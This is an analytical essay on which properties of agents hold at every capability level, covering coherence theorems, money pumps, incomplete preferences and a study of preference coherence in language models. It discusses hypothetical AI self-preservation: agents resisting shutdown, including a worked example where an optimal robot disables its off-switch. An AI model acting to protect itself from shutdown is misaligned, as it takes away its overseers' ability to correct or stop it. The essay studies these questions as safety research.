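# Which properties of agents hold at every level of capability, and whether they need testing at scale

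## What it means for a property to hold at every level of capability

The theory of agents studies systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. It draws on decision theory, economics and computer science, and AI safety researchers use its results to predict how AI systems far more capable than today's would behave. Coherence theorems, for instance, link consistent preferences to maximizing a single quantity, and power-seeking theorems concern the options that agents with very different goals would all prefer to keep open. AIXI and logical induction are mathematical descriptions of idealized reasoners. A more recent theorem derives facts about an agent's internal picture of the world from its success at long tasks.

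People who cite these results do not always say which levels of capability the results cover, where capability means how well a system achieves goals across a range of tasks. A result might apply to every agent, however weak, or only to an ideal agent that nobody could build.

The difference matters because engineers can test only the systems they have, and a safety method that works on a weak system may fail on a strong one, especially if capability rises sharply between tests. Some researchers hope to avoid this problem with mathematics about agents, since a theorem about all agents would cover the strong ones too. The research group Dovetail wants to use foundational mathematics of this kind to help humanity through the arrival of powerful AI, a mission that *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* quotes with approval.

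One example is the claim that a capable agent will avoid being shut down. The reasoning is that an agent cannot work towards its goal while it is off, so for nearly any goal it does better by staying on. This is the best-known instance of instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for most final goals, so most capable agents will pursue them.

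The claim that agents try to keep themselves running is false if it is meant to cover all agents. A chess program picks moves in order to win and cannot win with the power off, yet it does nothing to protect its power supply. Steve Omohundro, who made the argument early on, had a narrower class in mind. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, reports his claim as one about "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", which includes every kind of design but only systems that are capable enough. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains what "sufficiently" would have to mean here. In the case of an AI that guards its off-switch, there is probably no need to worry until the AI knows that it has an off-switch and that pressing it would keep the AI from achieving its other goals.

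An even narrower reading limits the claim to a perfect optimizer, which disables its switch whenever doing so is part of the best available plan. On this reading, the claim implies nothing about an agent that finds only fairly good plans.

The same English sentence covers all of these readings, so it is easy to shift between them. A reader's comment on *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, complains of such a shift. The commenter finds one picture in which the agents to study are extremely powerful, and another in which most of the difficulty comes earlier, while AI systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter would like control methods that work across a wide range of the levels between current systems and idealized optimizers.

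### Agents, policies and expected utility

For most of these results, an agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions based on what it has observed. The rule may be a lookup table, a search procedure or a neural network, and it may involve chance.

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. When an agent is unsure what an action will lead to, decision theorists weight each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results:

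EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities become 4, 2 and 8, the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella now yields 4 and leaving it yields 4.4, so the better choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order.

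An expected utility maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected utility under one fixed utility function. The encyclopedia presents expected utility maximization as an account of how people *should* choose, and notes that it makes faulty predictions about how they do choose in many real situations. Using it to forecast an AI system's behaviour treats it as a predictive theory, which needs separate support.

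Most agents of interest make more than one choice, and the usual model for this is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action) and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that, once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't change these probabilities. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

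Suppose a coffee robot earns a reward of 1 for every hour it works, and at the end of each hour there is a one-in-ten chance that someone switches it off permanently. The robot could instead spend the first hour disabling the switch, earning nothing in that hour and 1 in every hour afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving the switch alone is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3, while disabling it is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. With a discount factor of 0.5, leaving it alone is worth about 1.8 and disabling it is worth 1. The optimal policy is therefore to disable the switch at 0.9 and leave it alone at 0.5, with the changeover at about 0.76. Whether a perfect optimizer disables its switch thus depends on what it is optimizing.

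Regret measures how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible performance:

Regret(policy) = value of the best policy − value of this policy

In the first version of the umbrella case, leaving the umbrella at home has a regret of 5 − 4 = 1. A patient robot that never touches its switch has a regret of about 3.7, and the policy with less regret is the one that resists shutdown. Regret is useful because it applies to agents of middling ability as well as to perfect ones, whose regret is zero. But it is measured on one problem, so a robot with low regret at fetching coffee could have high regret at chess.

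### Four forms that a claim can take

The four forms below group claims about agents by which agents they cover. They are not a standard taxonomy. For simplicity, they treat the capability of each agent A as a single number, c(A). K is the class of agents a claim is about.

A *capability-invariant* property belongs to every agent in the class, however capable or incapable:

for every A in K, A has property P

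Regret, for example, is never negative, because no policy beats the best one. A less trivial example, from the theory of computation, is that no program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input, however fast the hardware. Invariance is informative about real systems only if the class K contains weak agents as well as strong ones. If only an agent with unlimited computation can be optimal at a task, then the claim "every optimal agent does P" covers no agent that anyone could build.

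A *graded* property holds to a degree that changes with capability. If d(A) measures how far an agent is from having the property fully, the most useful version has a stated bound:

for every A in K, d(A) ≤ f(c(A)), where f falls as capability rises

An agent that estimates a coin's bias by counting n flips has a typical error (standard deviation) of at most 1 / (2√n). This bound is 0.05 after 100 flips and 0.005 after 10,000, so anyone who knows how many flips the agent has counted can work out how far to trust its estimate. Many graded claims lack such a bound. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* observes that two very powerful chess engines are more likely to solve a problem the same way than two weak engines, whose quirks may lead them to different solutions. This is plausible, but it gives only the direction of the trend, not how much two mid-strength engines would differ.

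A *threshold* property appears only above some level:

there is a level c₀ such that, for every A in K, A has P only if c(A) ≥ c₀

Resistance to shutdown is the standard example. Arbital names two abilities that would together mark the threshold. One is "big-picture strategic awareness", which includes knowing that one is a computer with an off-switch. The other is "cross-domain consequentialism", the ability to reason backwards from a goal to actions that span several unrelated subjects. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can study the other's work and design a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure.

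These are thresholds in particular abilities, so a system's overall score on a set of tasks could be a poor indicator of whether it has crossed them. Some of Arbital's other thresholds depend on people as well as on the AI, such as the point at which a system finds strategies that its operators could not have thought of. The "only if" in the formula means that both abilities are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. The impatient coffee robot could have both in full and still have no reason to touch the switch.

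A *limiting* property is one that theorists have proved only for an agent with unlimited time, data or computation:

d(A) → 0 as c(A) → ∞

A chess player that could search every line of play to its end would never lose from a position it could have drawn. No physical machine can run that search, so this fact doesn't establish how well any actual engine plays. Guarantees that hold only in the limit share this weakness. An agent whose errors are guaranteed only to vanish eventually could still make large errors for its first trillion steps. A graded bound that shrinks to zero is a stronger guarantee, because it implies the limit but can't be derived from the limit alone.

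The closest existing terms describe safety proposals rather than properties of agents. Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, asks whether a proposal still works when the AI becomes more capable, and whether it at least fails gracefully when the AI is less capable than the designer assumed. A design fails to scale up if it relies on restrictions that a smarter system would get around. To show how a design can fail to scale down, he describes a system that predicts what humans would approve of and acts on those predictions. It takes only approved actions if its predictions are perfect, but otherwise the errors can multiply as it combines many predicted humans, until it is optimizing for a goal that looks random.

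In a comment on the post, Adam Shimi summarized the two tests as whether a proposal breaks in the limit of optimality and whether it works only in that limit. The second test is easy to neglect. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, opens with its author admitting that he had not seen the point of this test until recently.

### Theorems and bridging premises

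If a theorem's assumptions hold, its conclusion follows. Experiments have no bearing on whether the theorem is true, so a sceptic has to find a mistake in the proof. Applying the theorem to a real system also requires a *bridging premise*, the empirical claim that the system meets the assumptions closely enough for the conclusion to apply. A proof cannot establish this premise.

Physics has long separated what can be derived about an idealized system from what has to be measured in a real one. Ladyman's *Idealization* lists the perfectly rational agents of economics alongside the ideal gas laws, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* groups them with frictionless planes. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. Physicists can derive it for point-like particles that exert no forces on each other at a distance. Real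 molecules have size and do exert such forces, so the law's accuracy for a real gas has to be measured.

The usual measure of how closely a gas follows the ideal gas law is the ratio PV / nRT, which equals 1 for an ideal gas. For air at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the ratio is 0.9999 at a pressure of 1 bar and about 1.32 at 500 bar. The law's derivation is still sound at 500 bar, but the air no longer meets its assumptions. Between these pressures, the ratio dips to 0.99 at around 60 bar and then climbs back through 1 somewhere between 100 and 150 bar, where the effects of attraction and repulsion between the molecules cancel. An experimenter who measured only at that point would find excellent agreement with the law in a gas that violates its assumptions. At 100 kelvin, the ratio drops from 0.89 at 5 bar to 0.05 at 10 bar because the air has turned to liquid.

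Sometimes the bridging premise has a known range. Ladyman's example is the simple pendulum, whose textbook law holds only for swings of less than about 10 degrees, because the derivation replaces the sine of the angle with the angle in radians. The angle is larger than its sine by about half a percent at 10 degrees and by 57 percent at 90 degrees.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Ronald Laymon a general condition for carrying conclusions from an ideal case to real ones: as a system's properties get closer to the ideal, its behaviour must get closer to the ideal behaviour. Room-temperature air breaks this condition over part of its range, since lowering the pressure from the crossing point to 60 bar brings the gas nearer to the ideal conditions but moves its behaviour further from the ideal law. In other cases, which physicists call singular limits, behaviour at the limit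 differs from the behaviour that systems approach as they near it. That agents in the intermediate range approach the ideal optimizer in an orderly way is therefore a separate bridging premise.

Nancy Cartwright holds that fundamental laws "are true only of the objects in the model". Ladyman doubts that abstract theory and concrete model are distinct enough to support so strong a conclusion, since even the "concrete" pendulum is an abstraction. His view seems more useful for studying agents, because it leaves room to ask how closely a given system fits the model.

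Arguments about AI often combine a result about agents that meet certain conditions with the claim that real agents will meet them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) proves results about agents that maximize expected utility, and calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". The assumption leaves an agent's final goals open but requires the agent to pursue them in one particular way. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* adopts a related distinction from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow between two theses. The first is that power would be useful for achieving a relevant range of goals, and the second adds that superintelligent agents will pursue such things. A proof about goals and options could establish the first, but the second also depends on which goals the agents have and how rational they are.

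People who hope to need few experiments can point to computer science. *Agent foundations* argues that once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to engineer, they could make progress on important questions without checking with reality. That describes computability theory fairly, and the approach worked because real computers fit the definition well, apart from their finite memory, which made the bridging premise easy to accept. No definition of an agent is as widely accepted yet. The main candidate is the expected utility maximizer, and the usual argument for it is that any other kind of agent exposes itself to sure losses, which training or competition would tend to remove. Tarsney is sceptical of that argument, and its strength depends on what the coherence theorems assume.

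## Coherence theorems and the agents they apply to

The best known of these theorems is the expected utility theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 0.6 chance of getting wet and a 0.4 chance of staying dry with free hands. The theorem has four axioms:

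- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.
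- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a chance p of A to the same chance p of B, when both come with the same alternative C.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that, for every pair of lotteries,

the agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B)

Only the zero point and the unit of U are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 9, or adding 100 to each, leaves every choice the same.

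The utilities come from the agent's own choices. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility. The first walker in the umbrella example, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, is indifferent between staying dry with an umbrella and a gamble with equal chances of staying dry without one and getting wet. For the walker with utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the gamble would need a one in three chance of staying dry without an umbrella.

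The theorem applies to any agent whose preferences obey the axioms, whatever its capability, from a device that only ranks three options to a superintelligence. It doesn't show that violating the axioms leads to losses, so it gives no agent a reason to obey them. Defenders of the axioms usually use money-pump arguments to supply one.

### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a dollar to swap any of them for one it prefers. It starts with A and $100. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. It then pays a dollar to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, which leaves it with A and $97. After 33 rounds of these three trades, it has A and $1.

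Decision theorists call this a *dominated strategy*, meaning another available strategy does at least as well in every respect the agent cares about and better in at least one. Here the better strategy is to keep A and refuse to trade. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* adapts a version from Omohundro. A passenger pays $50 for each of three taxi rides, from Berkeley to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley, and ends up $150 poorer in the same place.

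Violations of independence can also cost money. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses a version of the Allais paradox, an experiment on human choice. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of zero, the first preference requires U($1 million) > 0.9 × U($5 million). The second requires 0.45 × U($5 million) > 0.5 × U($1 million), which is equivalent to 0.9 × U($5 million) > U($1 million) and contradicts the first. No utility function over amounts of money therefore fits both preferences.

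A trader can profit from someone with both preferences by telling them that a coin flip will decide whether they play, and that a switch will determine whether they play for the certain million or the 90% chance of five million. Before the flip, they face a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to set the switch to the larger prize. If the coin lands in their favour, they now prefer the certain million and pay another penny to set the switch back. They lose two pennies if they play and one if they don't, and they could have kept the money by leaving the switch alone.

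The philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructed arguments of this sort for all four axioms in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). His argument for continuity is weaker than the others because it does not end in a sure loss. An agent that violates continuity might refuse any risk of outcome C, however small, and would therefore pay a penny to reduce a one-in-a-billion risk of C to zero. This may be excessive caution, but the agent does eliminate a risk in exchange for the penny.

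### From avoidable losses to coherent agents

Yudkowsky argues that optimization will lead AI systems to avoid such losses. He uses "optimization" for any process that improves a system, including training, programmers' repairs and changes the system makes to itself. The process need not involve decision theory. The passenger's programmers would notice $150 of pointless taxi fares and fix the fault, and a learning algorithm would reinforce cheaper behaviour. On Arbital, he therefore expects strong and general optimization to remove behaviour that is clearly worse than some alternative, as long as the alternative takes little computation.

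Yudkowsky doesn't expect any physical machine to be perfectly coherent, because that would take too much computation. In a dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which *Agency and Coherence* quotes, he describes a trained system's consistency as "an imperfect bounded shadow of a higher unbounded structure", namely utility. His example is a system that trades five apples for something on Monday, then on Tuesday trades it for two oranges and the oranges for four apples. Training against the loss of the fifth apple changes only a few local habits, but many such changes can add up to behaviour that works mostly toward the same ends. He compares this to arithmetic, where a person who takes only valid steps reaches a true conclusion without being able to test each line on every number.

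This is a graded claim with no stated bound, so it doesn't establish how close any particular system has come to expected utility maximization.

He also makes a weaker claim, that people will not be able to predict any large inconsistency in a highly optimized agent. If a person can foresee an inconsistency, the agent has enough computing power to foresee it too, and if it is damaging enough for people to care about, the agent benefits from removing it. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a mathematical claim A is, and the agent answers 30%. They then ask how likely it is that A and a lemma B are both true. The agent realizes that B would help to prove A and answers 40%. The answers conflict, because A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. An observer might notice the conflict afterwards but, according to the weaker claim, could not have predicted it.

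Whether this holds depends on the observer as well as the agent. A system in the intermediate range may be better than its observers at programming and worse at planning a month's work, so the claim would cover its programming but not its planning. Yudkowsky further concludes that people who can't predict an agent's specific inconsistencies should reason about it as though it were coherent. This doesn't seem to follow, because a novice who can't tell which of a strong chess player's moves are mistakes can still know from past results that the player loses one game in ten, and should bet accordingly.

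Yudkowsky himself lists several exceptions. Developers might produce a powerful system by running a fixed algorithm on enormous amounts of hardware and preventing it from modifying itself, so that little optimization acts on its inconsistencies. Some inconsistencies might also be harmless to the agent. He advises against any safety method that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents turned out not to be coherent in this sense. He calls the demonstrations in his 2017 essay "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" rather than proofs.

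### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem places no restriction on what counts as an outcome. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that this freedom removes the theorem's predictive content. If an outcome is a whole history of the world, one can always define

U(history) = 1 if the agent acts throughout as it in fact would, and 0 otherwise

Every agent maximizes this function, whatever it does. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the objection with a creature that only twitches on the ground, since it might want to make exactly those twitches. Similarly, an agent that loses three dollars in a money pump may have wanted to own A, then C, then B, then A again, and thought the variety was worth the money. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home also ends up where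 they started without having made a mistake.

So one version of the claim holds at every level of capability, namely that every agent maximizes expected utility under some utility function. Because this is as true of the twitching creature as of a superintelligence, it cannot be used to predict anything about either.

Knowing that an agent maximizes utility may not help an observer predict what it will do. For example, an agent might make three yes-or-no choices in a row, with its utility depending on the exact sequence of choices. If the observer has no information about how the utilities are distributed among the eight possible sequences, each is equally likely to be the best one. The observer then has a one in eight chance of guessing what the agent will do, even after learning that it is a perfect maximizer. Including the agent's observations in the sequence doesn't improve the odds,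 at least where its actions determine what it observes.

The claim rules out some behavior once we restrict what the preferences can be about. For example, if utility depends only on the agent's final possessions and more money is always better, an agent that maximizes utility won't pay three dollars to end up with the same A it started with.

Yudkowsky's examples contain restrictions of this kind. In one, a hospital administrator called Robert has a fixed budget and cares only about how many lives he saves. His options include a liver transplant that costs $1 million and saves one life, and a dialysis machine that costs $100,000 and saves three. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he could reverse both decisions, save two more people and have $900,000 left over. In general, if no single price per life fits Robert's choices, he could save more people with the same money,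 setting aside complications with purchases too large for the remaining budget. This result depends on Robert caring only about saving lives. If he also cared about the order in which he signed the cheques, he could defend any set of purchases.

Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace develops such a connection. She points out that evidence can change the probability of a behaviour without ruling it out. Observers may be able to excuse any behaviour as coherent, but an agent can still have real internal preferences that conflict, which gives it a reason to change. She compares two parked cars, one with a couple who are happy to sit there and one with a couple who can't agree whether to drive to the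 mountains or the sea. The cars look alike from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

Her more realistic case is a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes that the upgrade was for. Some utility function fits this sequence of choices exactly. But if the assistant internally values both a better membership and more money for its owner, and weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, then both it and its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency.

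This reply works only if the system has internal preferences, which is another bridging premise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that some possible systems may be under no pressure towards coherence because they have no preferences of the relevant kind. Grace adds that it is unclear what should count as a preference when an agent's preferences conflict.

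Pressure towards coherence also doesn't determine which coherent agent will result. Suppose a system prefers running to being paused, being paused to being off, and being off to running. Reversing any one of these preferences removes the cycle, and which one is reversed determines whether the system ranks running, being paused or being off first. Only ranking running first gives it a reason to protect its switch. Grace guesses that reformed agents will mostly resemble their earlier selves with less internal conflict, and that wasting less effort will make them more effective at pursuing goals. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still give inconsistent answers to the Allais problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, although engineers may be able to correct an AI system much faster.

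### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems that AI safety researchers have often cited as proof that any agent which can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer is liable to play dominated strategies. Thornley found that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which derive sure losses from inconsistent probabilities, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

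Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses "coherence theorem" more broadly, to include results that map decisions or beliefs with certain properties onto a mathematical structure, and such theorems plainly exist. But under this broader definition, the argument still requires a reason to expect agents to have complete preferences.

An agent's preferences are incomplete if it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. One can tell a gap from indifference by slightly improving one of the options. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose the first once it holds eleven, but someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

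*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) works out what remains of expected utility theory without completeness. It represents an agent by a set of pairs instead of a single one, where each pair is a utility function and a probability distribution. The agent prefers one option to another only if every pair ranks it higher. Suppose the egg is worth $1,000 and the album's value ranges from $500 to $2,000 across the pairs. The egg plus $1 then ranks above the album on some pairs and below it on others, while the egg plus $1,001 ranks above it on all of them. An agent with gaps in its preferences is therefore still predictable wherever all the pairs agree. If every pair ranks staying switched on above being shut down, the gaps don't make the agent easier to shut down.

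The standard money pump against preference gaps uses the egg, the album and a third option, the egg minus one dollar. The agent has no preference between the egg and the album, so it may swap the egg for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so it may swap again and end up with the egg it started with and one dollar less. But its preferences don't require it to make either swap. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding the agent to choose any option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

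He also argues that the rule never forces the agent to act against its own preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A earlier, so the rule now forbids the worse option B, and the only other option, C, is worse still. By transitivity C is also worse than A, so both options are worse than A. An agent that foresaw this choice would have taken A and never reached it. The argument therefore requires an agent that remembers what it has refused, knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards from the end. An agent without these abilities can still lose the dollar, so the defence against the pump is available only above a certain level of capability.

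Gustafsson makes the strongest case on the other side, using money pumps to argue that all four axioms, including completeness, are requirements of rationality. His argument for completeness applies only to an agent that ignores, at its second choice, what it turned down at the first. That may be a reasonable demand on a rational person, but developers can build a system that remembers its rejected options and takes them into account. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson assumes completeness in his money pumps for the other three axioms, so an agent with incomplete preferences may avoid those as well.

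*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives a different reply. Wentworth had once seen nothing wrong with an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has and never trades for the other topping, but he later concluded that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. An example shows how such preferences can leave a system worse off. A system cares about speed and safety, and accepts a change only if neither score falls. One offer would add 10 points of speed and take away 1 point of safety, and a second would do the reverse. If the system judges each offer separately, it refuses both, although accepting both would have gained it 9 points on each score.

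If the system knows that both offers are coming, it can plan to accept them without deciding how much safety a gain in speed is worth. If offers arrive at random, it needs a general rule for which ones to take, and a good rule will look much like an exchange rate between speed and safety. The system would then appear from outside to have complete preferences.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) disputes Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion and presents theorems meant to show that agents can keep their gaps without playing strictly dominated strategies. The debate then turned to trammelling, in which an agent's earlier choices push it towards acting as though it had no gaps. A commenter on Petersen's post objects that his proposal only moves all the trammelling to the very first moment instead of preventing it. If this is right, an observer who saw only the later choices could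 mistake the agent for an ordinary expected utility maximizer, but the gaps would still have affected which plan it adopted at the start.

This question matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use gaps to build agents that let people shut them down. An agent with a gap between running and being off might have no reason to give up anything to control the switch. The work on incomplete preferences shows that such an agent can still avoid sure losses. It doesn't show that training will produce one, or that the gaps would survive further training.

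### The computational cost of coherence

Most of the examples so far involve only a few options, so finding inconsistencies takes little work. Beliefs show more clearly how much work it can take. An expected utility maximizer needs consistent probabilities, and Yudkowsky gives an example of what can happen without them. Someone thinks that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. In exchange for one apple, a trader offers them 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. They calculate an expected return of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples and accept, although they are certain to get back only 0.8.

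With n yes-or-no propositions there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers, and a full set of beliefs assigns a probability to each one. Three hundred propositions have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine can store a list that long, so a real agent holds probabilities for some statements and works out others as it needs them. Together, these probabilities may be ones that no complete list could produce.

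Checking an agent's beliefs in small groups can miss an inconsistency. Suppose an agent gives each of three statements a probability of 0.5 and is certain that at most one of them is true. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but the three probabilities add up to 1.5, when they should total at most 1. If the agent pays 50 cents each for three tickets, one for each statement, and a ticket pays a dollar if its statement is true, the agent spends $1.50 and gets back at most $1. With 101 such statements at a probability of 0.01 each, any hundred are consistent, so the inconsistency appears only when all 101 probabilities are added up, and the agent's guaranteed loss is one cent.

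Simple addition finds these faults because the statements are related in a simple way. The general problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is to determine whether any assignment of probabilities to the 2ⁿ combinations would produce the probabilities given for some logical statements. This is at least as hard as ordinary satisfiability, the problem of determining whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, because giving every condition a probability of 1 turns the ordinary problem into the probabilistic one. No known method for satisfiability avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If the time required doubles with each extra proposition, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more propositions in the same time.

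Full coherence over arbitrary beliefs therefore holds only in the limit. Many practical cases are much easier than the worst case. An agent can also reduce the work by tracking 20 propositions instead of 300, but it will then miss distinctions that may matter.

The inconsistencies that remain can be large. Suppose someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, shows an agent the product, and asks how likely the smaller prime is to end in 3. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so an agent that can't factor the product should answer about 25%. But the answer follows logically from the product, so perfectly coherent beliefs would put the probability at 0 or 1. If the agent is willing to buy or sell, for 25 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the smaller prime ends in 3, the person who chose the primes is certain to profit.

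The person offering the bet may be far less capable than the agent, because multiplying is much easier than factoring. This case is an exception to the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's weaker claim, since a person can predict the inconsistency in advance and the agent lacks the computing power to remove it. The agent can decline the bet if it suspects a trap, but its beliefs remain incoherent. Logical induction addresses how an agent should assign probabilities to such questions, but its guarantees hold only in the limit.

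### Which losses selection would remove first

An inconsistency is worth removing if

how often the situation arises × the loss each time > the cost of finding and applying a correction

A three-dollar cycle that came up every day would cost an agent $1,095 a year, and the agent could avoid it by remembering its last three trades. Selection should remove that flaw quickly. The set of 101 tickets costs a cent and is harder to detect. The secret primes cost nothing unless someone who knows the answer wants to bet.

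How often these situations arise depends partly on whether other agents are present. *Agency and Coherence*, a post its author labels as speculation, argues that an incoherent agent on its own falls into traps only when they happen to occur, whereas coherent agents would seek out an incoherent one and exploit it. Developers generally train machine learning models in environments without other agents, so the author expects weaker pressure towards coherence on these models than on agents that must deal with clever opponents, though he thinks enough training could make up for this.

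Competition can fail to eliminate cyclic preferences. Suppose three members of a company's board rank three plans as X, Y, Z; as Y, Z, X; and as Z, X, Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies in competitive markets have long used majority voting, presumably because outsiders rarely get the chance to charge a board each time it changes its mind. A rival can take a company's money more easily by having better information than by exploiting such a cycle, so a company that wants to protect itself has more urgent things to fix than its voting rule. Likewise, an AI system and the people who train it could have more urgent things to fix than cyclic preferences.

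Greater intelligence might create new inconsistencies, because a system that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Three options contain only one set of three that could form a cycle, while 100 options contain 161,700. Psychologists have reported that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do.

Speed can also outweigh consistency. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compares an agent that is coherent at every step with a slightly faster one that makes errors on 1% of its steps. If a single error ruins the whole attempt, the faster agent wins whenever it makes none. This happens more than half the time on tasks of up to 68 steps (0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.505), but less than half the time on longer ones. With an error rate of 0.1%, the limit rises to 692 steps. The calculation is simplified, since real agents can often notice and repair their mistakes,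 but it suggests that selection for longer tasks would favor consistency more strongly than selection for short ones.

An AI system in the intermediate range is therefore likely to be consistent in some areas and inconsistent in others. It should be most consistent about money, time and other resources in the kinds of task it was trained on, because errors there are frequent and lead to large losses. There is less reason to expect consistency between separate conversations. If developers score each training episode on its own, a model loses nothing by preferring A to B in one episode and B to A in the next. Rare choices should also receive little correction, and the choice of whether to accept being switched off is among the rarest in ordinary training. A model that handles a budget flawlessly could still have no settled preference about shutdown, so researchers would have to test for one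 directly.

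## Whether larger language models have more coherent preferences

Yudkowsky argues that optimization makes agents more coherent, but his argument doesn't predict how much more. Companies release large language models in many sizes, so researchers can measure the effect by giving all of them the same choices.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it preferred, allowing only the answers A and B. They repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each option. They measured capability by a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects.

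More capable models were more decisive, meaning they chose the same option more consistently. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete, but it is a rough sign. A forced choice doesn't allow the answer "neither", so a model with one of Thornley's preferential gaps could look the same as an indifferent one. A model that always answers A also ends up at 50% when researchers average over both orders of the options. More capable models could therefore seem more decisive partly because they favour one position less.

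Preference cycles became rarer with scale, and in the largest models they occurred in less than 1% of triples. A model that chose at random would have cycles in 25% of triples, because the three pairwise choices among three options have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles.

The researchers also tested whether a single utility function could account for each model's choices. Because models don't always give the same answer twice, they used a Thurstonian model, which represents an outcome's utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

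P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the means and spreads to each model's choices, then checked how often the fitted utilities picked out the option that the model actually favoured. This accuracy rose steadily with scale.

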